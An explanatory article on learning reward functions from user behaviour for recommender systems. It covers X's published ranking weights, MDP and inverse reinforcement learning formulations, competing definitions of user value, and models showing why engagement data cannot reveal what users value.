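# Learning a reward function from user behaviour for recommender systems

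## What a recommender optimises and what a reward function is

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user, such as posts in a social media feed, videos on a streaming service or products in an online shop. To rank items, the software gives each one a score, and somebody has to decide what that score measures. The obvious candidate is user value, meaning how good a recommendation is for the person who receives it, in whatever sense the designer has defined. Nobody can record user value directly, so engineers have built most ranking scores from the clicks, likes, replies and viewing time that platforms can record.

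Learning a reward function from behaviour is an attempt to get closer to user value with the same records. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and a decision-maker, called an agent, acts to maximise the total of those numbers over time. Engineers usually write the function by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they instead infer a reward function that would account for what people did.

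### From candidates to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually clear view of a working recommender because it published large parts of its ranking code in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and described four stages. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from accounts that fit a model of the user's interests. Machine-learning models then score every candidate. Next, filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that carry a safety flag. The last stage mixes in advertisements.

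Nothing in the scoring stage estimates whether a post is good. In the documentation for its May 2026 release, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that a user might take on a post. They include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, dwelling on the post and following its author, and also tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, reads the user's engagement history and predicts a probability for each action. The system then adds the predictions up:

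$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $i$ on this post, and $w_i$ is a weight, positive for actions such as likes and negative for actions such as blocks. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

The 2025 release left out the weights, so Bekavac and Mayer could establish what the code did but not how much each reaction counted. X published them in August 2026, in a release that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* covers through TechCrunch's report. Social Media Today listed the main ones:

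| Predicted action | Approximate weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting | −234 |

Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code. Each weight in the table multiplies the probability that a viewer will take an action, which the model predicts before the viewer has done anything. Social Media Today presents the weights as points per action, but a post does not lose 234 points when somebody reports it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code, adds that the weights also compensate for how often people take each action. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and only a very large weight lets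 it affect the order. The table therefore does not show how much X cares about each action.

The example below shows what the weights do, using two posts and counting only likes, replies and reposts. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are X's. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X cut the reply weight from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5 in August 2026, while the weights for likes and reposts stayed at 0.5 and 1.

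| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political provocation | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Photographs of a restored boat | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

With the old weight, the provocation ranks first because 13.5 × 0.06 alone adds 0.81 to its score. With the new weight, the boat ranks first, although the predictions are the same in both columns. If the model also predicts a 1 per cent chance of a "not interested" tap on the provocation, at a weight of −43, the provocation's score under the 2026 weights falls from 0.33 to −0.10.

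Li and Gao distinguish predicting how a user will react, which is forecasting, from setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgement by the platform. The platform can check a forecast against the next day's logs, but it can check a weight that way only if somebody first says what the score is for. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) make the same separation in the mathematical model in *Choosing the Right Weights*. They define an item's true value as how the user would value it on reflection, and treat this as a different quantity from the weighted score. The predictions that go into the score combine value with the user's bias towards engaging in a given way, statistical noise, and the producer's efforts to provoke a reaction.

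Most of the actions in X's list are engagement signals, which are recorded actions such as a click, a like, a share or a length of viewing. Explicit feedback is what a user deliberately tells the system about an item, such as a rating, a survey answer or a tap on "not interested". Authors differ on where to draw the line between the two. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) counts a purchase as explicit feedback, but under the definition here it is an engagement signal, because the buyer is acquiring an item and not reporting on a recommendation.

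The difference matters in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed two features of the 2023 code. The code gave negative feedback a high weight, which lets users teach the system what they don't want, and it apparently did not predict dwell time. Predicting dwell time would favour posts that people stare at without wanting to see more of them. X's 2026 model does predict it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weight is 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds of expected viewing add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

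### The feed as a sequence of decisions

A weighted sum scores each post for the reactions it is likely to draw now. But what a system shows now also affects what the user will want ten minutes later, and whether they are still there. To represent this, researchers use the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, and Lin and colleagues both describe the MDP's five parts. Suppose the feed belongs to a user named Ana.

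- The states $S$ are the situations in which the system has to choose. A state might hold Ana's profile and the last few items she engaged with: two cooking videos, say, and a news clip.
- The actions $A$ are the items the system could show next. There may be millions.
- The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Shown a third cooking video, Ana may watch it, skip it or close the app.
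- The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking that action in that state, for example 1 if Ana clicks and 0 if she doesn't.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Anything from the past that matters must therefore be part of the state. If Ana grows bored over an hour of cooking videos but the state holds only her last three items, the model cannot represent her boredom.

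A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Suppose a sensational clip gives a reward of 1, but Ana leaves after watching it. A good tutorial gives 0.6, and she stays for two more items worth 0.6 each. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so the clip has the higher value, 1 to 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the tutorial has the higher value because it is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486, or about 1.63, while the clip is still worth 1.

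So the MDP accounts for future rewards, but it does not determine what the reward should be. Chen and colleagues describe the reward in these systems as a pre-defined function containing several factors, and the feedback behind it is normally whether the user clicked. A designer could also use X's weighted sum as the reward. In either case, a person has chosen the reward values, and a better learning algorithm will only maximise that reward more effectively.

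### Two agents and two rewards

Every line in a feed's log records two choices. For example, the system chose to show Ana a cooking video, and Ana chose to watch it. Either the system or the user can be the agent in a Markov decision process (MDP).

Chen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the system is the agent and the user is its environment. The reward is then whatever the platform has its software maximise. The roles can also be reversed, so that Ana is the agent and her actions are to watch, scroll, like, reply or leave. The recommender is part of her environment because it determines what she sees after each action, and the reward is a number that accounts for what she does.

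The two are easy to confuse because the same data can be used to estimate both. An analyst who infers a reward from the system's choices recovers, at best, the platform's objective. That would have been useful to an auditor in 2025, when the weights were missing, but it gives no information about what is good for Ana. To learn about her, the analyst has to model her choices among the few items on her screen, since she never saw the other 1,700 candidates and so didn't reject them.

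Some designs use the user's reward to train the system. Chen and colleagues describe one, Cascading DQN, whose model of the user includes a reward function for each person, generated to explain that person's behaviour. The simulated user picks among the options with probabilities $\phi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}[r(s_t, a_t)] - R(\phi)/\eta$$

Without the second term, the user would always choose the item with the highest reward. $R(\phi)$ is a penalty. If it grows as the user's choices become more concentrated on a few items, the user chooses the highest-reward item most often but sometimes chooses another. The larger $\eta$ is, the less the penalty matters.

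Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a known reward, whereas IRL tries to find the reward from behaviour. The analyst has the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, together with a record of what an agent did, $(s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), \dots$, and looks for a reward function $r$ that explains that behaviour. This requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how what the agent wants is linked to what it does, including its mistakes. Without a choice model, every reward is compatible with every behaviour. The model might assume that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected return, or that it usually does but errs more often when two options are close.

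### Why weights set by hand are unsatisfactory

Platforms build scores from engagement because, as the researcher Ziv Epstein says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), "engagement is easy to measure." Choosing the weights is harder, and X's recent changes show how one company has done it. In an August 2026 post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", because angry replies led the system to show people more of the same. X responded by raising the reply weight for friends' posts. Bier called this a 15x boost, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the published code adds 15 to the base weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other.

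The tuning has continued since. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows the releases, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order of the feed unchanged. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the like weight to about 79 times. It is hard to see how anyone could know by inspection that 79 is closer to the right ratio than 86.

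In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) reviewed how large platforms had fixed problems with their recommenders and found the practice fundamentally reactive. Designers fix the problems they happen to notice, one at a time and often after they have become widespread. A fix can also create the next problem. For example, optimising for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Stray and colleagues add that even the designers often cannot tell what values their metrics represent.

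Another weakness is that a weight gives each action a single meaning. X's probabilities differ from viewer to viewer, but its weights are mostly constants in a configuration file, so a predicted reply from someone who argues with strangers counts as much as one from someone who answers questions about gardening. Experts disagree about what a reply usually signifies. Li and Gao class replies as slow, thoughtful engagement, and in their data replies make up 46.4% of the engagement on posts from high-credibility sources, compared with 33.0% on posts from low-credibility ones. Bier blamed predicted replies for ragebait, though both views may be right about different replies.

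It is also unclear whether better weights would be enough. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election, and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of low-credibility posts, or made it worse. It helped to change the form of the score so that a post received full amplification only if the model predicted enough replies and quotes. This result comes from a simulation and assumes that replies are thoughtful. But even without it, when a score is a sum, enough predicted likes can always make up for the lack of anything else.

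Learning the reward from behaviour looks attractive partly because the data already exist, in far larger quantities than a survey could collect. People constantly make trade-offs, such as between a long video and three short ones or between another post and going to bed. A fitted reward would take its weights from those trade-offs instead of having them chosen in a meeting, and the weights could differ from person to person. Ana's click rate depends on the recommender that produced it, but a reward function, if it is right, describes what she wants and should still hold when the recommender changes. Stray and colleagues also suggest a more modest use, inverse reward design, which treats the designer's hand-written objective as evidence of what the designer intended rather than as a definitive statement of it.

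The reward is hard to get right, though, because Ana's behaviour reflects habit and tiredness as well as her judgement of what was worth watching. A reward that explains all of her behaviour will include the habit and tiredness too.

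## Deciding what user value should mean

Suppose Ana watches clips about a celebrity feud until one in the morning and wishes at breakfast that she had gone to bed. Whether the clips had value for her depends on how the designer defines value, and viewing data can't settle that. The designer has to choose the definition before fitting the reward, because it determines which part of her behaviour the learned reward should reproduce.

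Researchers often don't define user value. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommenders are usually justified as satisfying people's preferences, but that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked at AI more broadly. They annotated 94 papers on fitting AI systems to human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

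### Five candidate definitions

Momentary enjoyment is how good an item feels while Ana watches it. The best evidence would be her report at that moment, perhaps through a prompt that interrupts the video. Viewing time is weaker evidence, because people also keep watching things that upset them. If value means momentary enjoyment, the feud clip is more valuable than a dry explanation of her new rental contract, even if she is glad afterwards that she watched the explanation.

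Satisfaction just after viewing can also rank two videos on the same subject differently from enjoyment during viewing. One video promises a trick for fixing a dripping tap but turns out to be padding, so Ana enjoys four minutes of suspense and then feels cheated. A slower video bores her a little but helps her fix the tap. Platforms already gather this kind of evidence. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) reports that Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and that YouTube asks them to evaluate earlier recommendations.

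Judgement on reflection is what Ana would say about her viewing if she had more time and information and could see the whole pattern. She may be satisfied with each of the forty comedy clips she watched in a month, but look back and wish she had swapped thirty of them for the documentary series she never started. Her satisfaction and her judgement on reflection would then put the next comedy clip and the documentary in opposite orders. Stray and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a platform could collect evidence of such judgements by showing users a summary of their past month, giving them time to think, and asking how happy they were with it or how well it matched their goals.

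People's considered answers can differ widely from their quick reactions. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes an experiment in which Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to react to eight Facebook posts as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight comparable posts, according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. When they later arranged posts into a feed for an invented persona, their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random orderings did.

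The sample cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers kept only people who had one. They turned away just four people for lacking it, but the criterion was easy to meet. A participant had to engage with low-quality news and then give that category no more than one coin.

What people say on reflection also depends on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants whose feed was based on an interview about what they wanted preferred it to a baseline feed 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. For participants who set up their feed through a structured manual procedure, the figures were 33% and 28%. *Compass* (2026) moved reflection into the feed itself. Its users said they felt more reflective and that browsing still felt casual, whereas one person in the comparison group, which had separate controls, forgot the controls existed.

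Measuring progress towards the user's own goals requires a stated goal and, usually, evidence from outside the feed. If Ana wants to speak Italian by June, the evidence is whether she can hold a conversation in June. This standard differs from reflection. After a hard week, Ana may fully endorse an evening of football highlights, but the goals standard still ranks the grammar lesson first because the highlights do nothing for her Italian. A goal can also be to acquire a new taste, such as learning to like opera. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against forbidding recommenders to change what people want, because users often consent to such changes. The system needs to know their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences.

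Well-being over months concerns how Ana's life is going. Researchers measure it by repeatedly giving people questionnaires, which may ask how strongly they agree that "the conditions of my life are excellent". It can conflict even with her own goals. If Ana has an eating disorder and wants to lose weight, a diet video serves that goal but harms her. A friend's holiday photographs may do her some good even though they don't help her lose weight.

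Companies that say they optimise for the long term rarely measure long-term benefit to users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), which draws lessons from recommenders, finds that "long-term value" in practice mostly means retention or sustained engagement, and that pursuing these can fail to reduce addiction and damage to relationships, or make them worse. A user might keep an app for a year because her friends organise everything there, so retention alone doesn't show that the app benefits her.

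Well-being is also hard to attribute to individual items. The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues cites an experiment in which people who deactivated their social media accounts for four weeks reported better well-being, but that result concerns the whole service, not its ranking. The synthesis also notes that people may take three to six months to adapt fully to a changed recommender. If Ana sees 200 items a day, she will have seen 36,000 in six months, and a single change in her questionnaire score is almost no evidence about any one of them. A reward function needs a number for each action. Enjoyment and satisfaction provide one directly, but the longer-term standards need another model to estimate which items contributed to an outcome.

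### How platforms have decided so far

In their 2021 review of large platforms, Stray and colleagues found a common routine. Staff notice a bad outcome and name a concept for it, such as clickbait. They then find a way to measure the concept, usually by training a classifier on labelled examples. Finally, they adjust the ranking to make instances of the concept rarer or more common. They can do this by adding the classifier's output to the training objective, by favouring product changes that improve the measurement, or by moving and removing items just before the user sees them.

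The history of clickbait shows why the labels matter. Early systems ranked by predicted clicks, which rewarded misleading headlines. Yahoo and Facebook added dwell time as a signal, and Facebook also compared how often people clicked a post with how often they shared it. Facebook and Flipboard later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Such classifiers worked better than hand-made measures alone, which Stray and colleagues attribute to more human feedback and a more flexible model. This is encouraging for learning a reward from data, but people had to decide that clickbait was the problem before the labelling could begin.

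They object that this routine, besides being reactive, first addresses the problems of designers and their social circles, and that designers' moral views determine what counts as a problem. Each new concept can take months or years of user research, labelling and training, which is too slow to keep up with billions of people in millions of communities.

The review proposes four directions. One is to develop better measures of whether a system serves people, borrowing from government well-being statistics. These combine reports of feelings, reports of facts such as whether someone went to work, and official figures. Another is to involve the people affected in the design. In one project, volunteer drivers, food donors, recipients and staff of a non-profit each helped build a model of their own preferences for matching donations with deliveries. The models then voted on each decision, and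 participants found the system fairer.

The remaining proposals concern how a system learns what people want. Interactive value learning would replace occasional surveys with an ongoing exchange in which users correct the system's model of their aims. Deliberative judgement would give more weight to informed and retrospective evaluations, such as the monthly summary, than to immediate reactions. IRL could contribute most to the interactive proposal, but it cannot replace participation, because inferring what Ana wants does not determine whether the drivers or the donors should have a say.

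### Effects that one user's reward cannot contain

The 2022 synthesis *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists many more values, including usefulness, control, privacy, well-being, safety, accuracy, diversity and environmental sustainability, with example indicators. One indicator of control is whether people agree with the statement "I feel in control of my news feed." The contributors merged four earlier lists, added items from other ethical traditions, and revised the result after about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and civil society organisations, discussed it.

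Some of these values can conflict for a single user. If a platform inferred from Ana's behaviour that she was ill, it could show her useful information early, but privacy is a reason not to make that inference. Other values concern people besides the user. Musicians and writers need an audience, other users can suffer harassment, and people who have never opened the app may find a quiet beach crowded because the app recommended it.

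Even a perfect reward for every user would miss such effects. Suppose 1,000 listeners each get 0.51 units of value from band A and 0.50 from band B, and the app has one slot to fill for each of them. Ranking by each listener's reward gives band A all 1,000 slots. Giving each band 500 slots would lower the total value to listeners by about 1%, from 510 to 505, and would give band B an audience. No listener's reward captures this trade-off, because it depends on how the slots are distributed across all listeners. Even if Ana's choices show that she cares about struggling musicians, her reward measures how much she cares, not what happens to them.

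A designer who wants to count both could write the objective as

$$J = \sum_u V_u + \sum_k \lambda_k E_k$$

where $V_u$ is the value to user $u$, each $E_k$ is an effect on others, such as exposure for little-known creators, and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. IRL can at best estimate the $V_u$. Even adding these together assumes that a unit of value means the same for every user. The synthesis discusses voting and other ways to combine people's preferences, but concludes that "there is no entirely bottom-up or value-neutral method of ethics". Somebody still has to decide what goes to a vote, whose votes count, and which rights a majority cannot remove.

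*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured one such trade-off in a field experiment with 9,386 people. Over six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds alone or applied one of five alternative rankings. One alternative, Add News, inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources. It reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also lowered an index of users' experiences on the platforms by 0.068. A reward based on those reported experiences would have penalised Add News.

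Both effects are small, and the conflict did not appear in every group. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a statistically significant drop in reported experience. The researchers found no effect on well-being when they pooled all five rankings. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 on X. So a designer would judge the results differently depending on whether they cared about society, reported experience, well-being or use.

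It is less clear whether a better measure of what users want would also help society. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that Twitter's users did not prefer the political tweets that its algorithm picked for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the reader. Kim and colleagues found that their participants' feeds had about as much political variety as the engagement-ranked feed, but those participants were choosing for somebody else from a deliberately balanced set of 15 posts.

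### Preferences or a richer account

The most common standard is that Ana's feed is good when it gives her what she prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises this view, states it as the thesis that an AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The view has considerable merit because Ana knows things about her life that no designer knows, and because people who disagree about how to live can use the same service without first reaching agreement. Preferences also give researchers a way to measure benefits. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over a bestseller list, although some gained much more than others.

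Defenders of preferences can count only informed choices, exclude those made under addiction, or look to what people want to want, rather than treating every click as a preference. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, takes the last approach, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which simply arise, and second-order desires, which a person endorses on reflection. Ana, for example, wants to watch the feud but wishes she didn't want to. Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires. Later work on reward learning models a similar distinction mathematically.

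Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the need for these repairs shows that preferences alone cannot define user value. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which choices are too compulsive to include, and neither decision can be made from a list of preferences. Their main complaint is that a preference ordering mixes what people care about with impulse, social pressure and habit, and contains no reasons. It can record that Ana ranks her friends' posts above the news, but not why.

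One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which keep people's reasons and give them a structure. In one method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they pay attention to. The method keeps considerations that matter in themselves and filters out slogans and means to an end. Participants then judge which of two values it would be wiser to follow in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its outcome were fair, even if their own value did not win.

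Such a model might record that Ana looks for chances to support her friends. It would then favour a post in which a friend asks for help with moving house over one in which the same friend argues with a stranger. It would also apply to kinds of post that she has never seen. But Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and a feed still needs a score. The most practical lesson for reward learning is that the inputs limit what the reward can distinguish. If the data only record that a post came from a friend, the fitted reward has to treat the request and the argument alike, however much data the designer collects.

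Another approach starts from what people are able to do. An essay in Tech Policy Press recommends the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, in which a person's observed behaviour shows only some of the options open to them. If Ana's feed never mentions the free evening classes in her town, she cannot reveal a preference for them, and a system that satisfies all her observed preferences may still leave her worse off than she could be.

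### The worry about paternalism

If value means something other than what Ana chooses in the moment, the system may withhold things she would happily click. Critics can fairly ask what entitles a company to do that. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues consider a platform that can infer that someone has an eating disorder, where research indicates that diet videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. They ask whether it is reasonable, or even obligatory, to override that person's expressed wish to see the videos, and they leave the question open.

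One reply is that no feed is neutral, since a company that ranks by clicks has also decided what is good for Ana or chosen not to consider it. This is true, but it does not justify any particular intervention. A stronger reply is that the company can use Ana's own standard. If she asks for fewer feud clips, the company is following her instructions when it shows her fewer. This works well for the feud clips but badly for the diet videos, because a person with an eating disorder may reflect carefully and still ask for them.

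Edelman and colleagues answer the objection that they impose one vision of the good life by comparing their models to a grammar, which constrains how people express themselves but not what they say. The comparison is only partly convincing. Their method filters out slogans, but they acknowledge that a phrase such as "family values" can either signal political loyalty or stand for a considered position, and somebody has to judge which. They also warn that an assistant that infers people's "true" values without principled limits may project arbitrary interpretations onto their behaviour. A learned reward carries the same risk, so if the model wrongly concludes that Ana really wants documentaries, she needs a way to correct it.

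*Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for well-being, proposes safeguards that would also suit a feed. Users would opt in to a mode that favours longer-term outcomes, the system would briefly explain any pushback in terms of their stated goals, and they could override it or switch modes. Brown also asks for recommenders that people can control and understand. But the 2022 synthesis reports that most controls attract no more than a few per cent of users, so nearly everyone else gets the default. That is a strong reason to publish the definition of user value behind the default, so that people who never open the settings can still find out about it and object.

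### A specification for a news feed

In a hypothetical example, a regional newspaper is building a feed for its app. Its designers define user value as readers' judgement on reflection because readers can give it within a week and about particular articles. They write the following before anyone fits a model.

1. An article has value for a reader to the extent that the reader, looking back over a summary of the week's feed, would judge it worth the time it took.
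2. Clicks, reading time and return visits are evidence about value. Nobody may report a rise in them as a rise in value.
3. Each week the newspaper invites a random sample of readers to review their summary and judge ten articles from it. If a crime video attracts more viewing than an explanation of the council budget but scores lower in these reviews, the budget article ranks higher for similar readers.
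4. Readers may state goals, such as following the harbour redevelopment or seeing less crime news. A stated goal takes priority over what the model infers from behaviour, until the reader removes it.
5. Accuracy and fair coverage of the region are not part of any reader's reward. The feed never recommends an article that has failed a fact-check, and at least one place in ten goes to news from the outlying districts, even if the reviews would rank it lower.
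6. Twice a year the newspaper compares the well-being of readers who have this feed with that of a randomly chosen group who have a chronological one. If the feed's readers do worse, the editors suspend it while they look for the cause.
7. Any reader can switch to the chronological feed. The ranked feed withholds material that a reader has asked for only in cases on a published list, and it tells the reader when it does so.
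8. A panel of readers, reporters and editors reviews these rules every six months and publishes its reasons for any change.

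## Why behaviour does not settle what users value

The newspaper will collect readers' considered judgements on only a small sample of its recommendations. For the rest, its designers have only records of behaviour. To fit a reward to those records, they need to know how behaviour relates to what readers value, but the records don't show that relationship.

### Revealed preference and the inversion problem

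Economists' standard way to infer preferences from choices is called revealed preference, and it goes back to a 1938 article by Paul Samuelson. If a person chooses one of two available things, the observer concludes that the person preferred it. This assumption often works well enough. Someone who buys oat milk every week, with cow's milk on the same shelf, probably prefers oat milk. A platform makes the same assumption when it treats engagement as a sign of what users want.

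*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) uses an imaginary appliance to show where learning preferences from behaviour fails. A smart pantry records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner never runs out of milk and discovers some new foods. But the owner also can't resist Doritos, and used to manage this by keeping only a few small bags at home. Because every bag gets eaten, the pantry orders large bags, and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. This outcome doesn't serve the manufacturer, which wants customers happy enough to buy another pantry. The pantry's forecasts are also accurate, since the owner eats everything it orders.

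Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because the goal depends on an unrecorded mental state and the analyst has to work backwards to it from behaviour. They compare the task to sonar. A submarine's crew measures how long a sound takes to travel to an object and back, then uses the speed of sound to calculate the distance. If the echo returns after two seconds and sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, the object is 1,500 metres away. The crew needs physics to work out the speed, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Timing a million more echoes would make the return time more precise but wouldn't reveal the speed. Similarly, a longer log improves the forecast of what Ana will watch, but it doesn't show how her watching relates to what she values.

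Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but in practice umpires call strikes in an irregular oval that is shorter and wider than the rectangle. An algorithm trained to predict umpires' calls would learn the oval, and anyone could find the error by checking the rule book. A recommender system trained on user behaviour could make a similar error, but there is no written definition of what users value to check it against.

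The best evidence from a real feed is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues summarise. The feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race (in the United States) or another religion (in India), even after the auditors accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued posts from these friends about as much as posts from friends in their own group. People may not admit such a bias to a researcher, but two other findings don't rely on self-reports. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and time pressure seemed to make choices more biased in a laboratory version of a recommender. The likely explanation is that people favour their own group when they scroll quickly, and the ranking reproduces this bias. *Functional Misalignment in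 Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the general point that the signals platforms collect in bulk disproportionately reflect fast, emotional responses.

Trusting only slower behaviour, such as comments, would reduce the problem but not solve it. Suppose posts from the other group get 20% fewer clicks than equally interesting posts and 10% fewer comments. Ana's considered judgement is more deliberate than clicking or commenting, so the data don't cover it. With that much deliberation, the gap might fall to zero, or it might level off at 8%. Working out which is right requires a theory of how bias changes with deliberation, and psychologists have mostly established the direction of such effects, not their size.

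Partial solutions can still be valuable. People click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones appear lower down. Researchers measured this position bias by tracking users' eyes. Search engines could then correct for it by combining this measurement, which came from outside the click data, with a model of how people read a page.

### Equal sessions with unequal value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes the pantry's mistake with a model simple enough to solve by hand. In the model, a platform aims only to serve its users' welfare, but it can observe only how long they stay.

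Ana sees one item after another. Four quantities describe her session:

- $v$ is the average worth of an item by her considered goals, as long as she is still getting something out of the session.
- Every item costs her 1, which is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that she would still gain from another. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
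- $p$ is the probability that an item has enough impulsive pull to take her straight to the next one, without considering whether to stop. The model's name for this is moreishness.

The session has two phases. In the first, Ana is still gaining. Let $L$ be the expected number of items in this phase. She sees one item, and with probability $q$ she stays in the phase and expects to see $L$ more, so $L = 1 + qL$ and therefore $L = 1/(1-q)$.

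The second phase begins when she has had enough. If the last item had no impulsive pull, she leaves at once. With probability $p$ she sees one more item and is then in the same position again. The expected number of extra items $M$ therefore satisfies $M = p(1 + M)$, which gives $M = p/(1-p)$. The expected session length is the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each item in the first phase brings her $v - 1$ after the cost of her time, and each extra item loses her 1. Her expected net utility is

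$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

These expressions match the paper's two equations when the outside option is worth 1. Another assumption is that Ana knows roughly what a visit is worth to her. If the second expression is negative, she doesn't open the app, and her session length and utility are both zero.

With $v = 2$, three versions of the feed give these results:

| $p$ | $q$ | Items she gains from | Extra items | Session length | Net utility |
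|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17/18 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0.9 | 10 (if she came) | 11.5 (if she came) | 0 | 0 |

The user views an average of 19 items per visit on each of the first two feeds, but the first is worth 17 times as much to her as the second. A visit to the third would last 21.5 items and leave her 1.5 units worse off, so she stays away.

In the same example, a platform could do harm while all its experiments succeed. Keep $v = 2$ and $q = 0.9$, and let the platform make its content more moreish by raising $p$. At $p = 0$, Ana sees 10 items and gains 10. At $p = 0.5$ she sees 11 and gains 9, at $p = 0.8$ she sees 14 and gains 6, and at $p = 0.9$ she sees 19 and gains 1. Every test shows longer sessions. Just above $p = 10/11$ (about 0.91), she quits the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this situation the setting with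 the longest sessions always leaves the user with exactly zero utility. They link the sudden exit to users who quit an app "cold turkey", often after being among its heaviest users.

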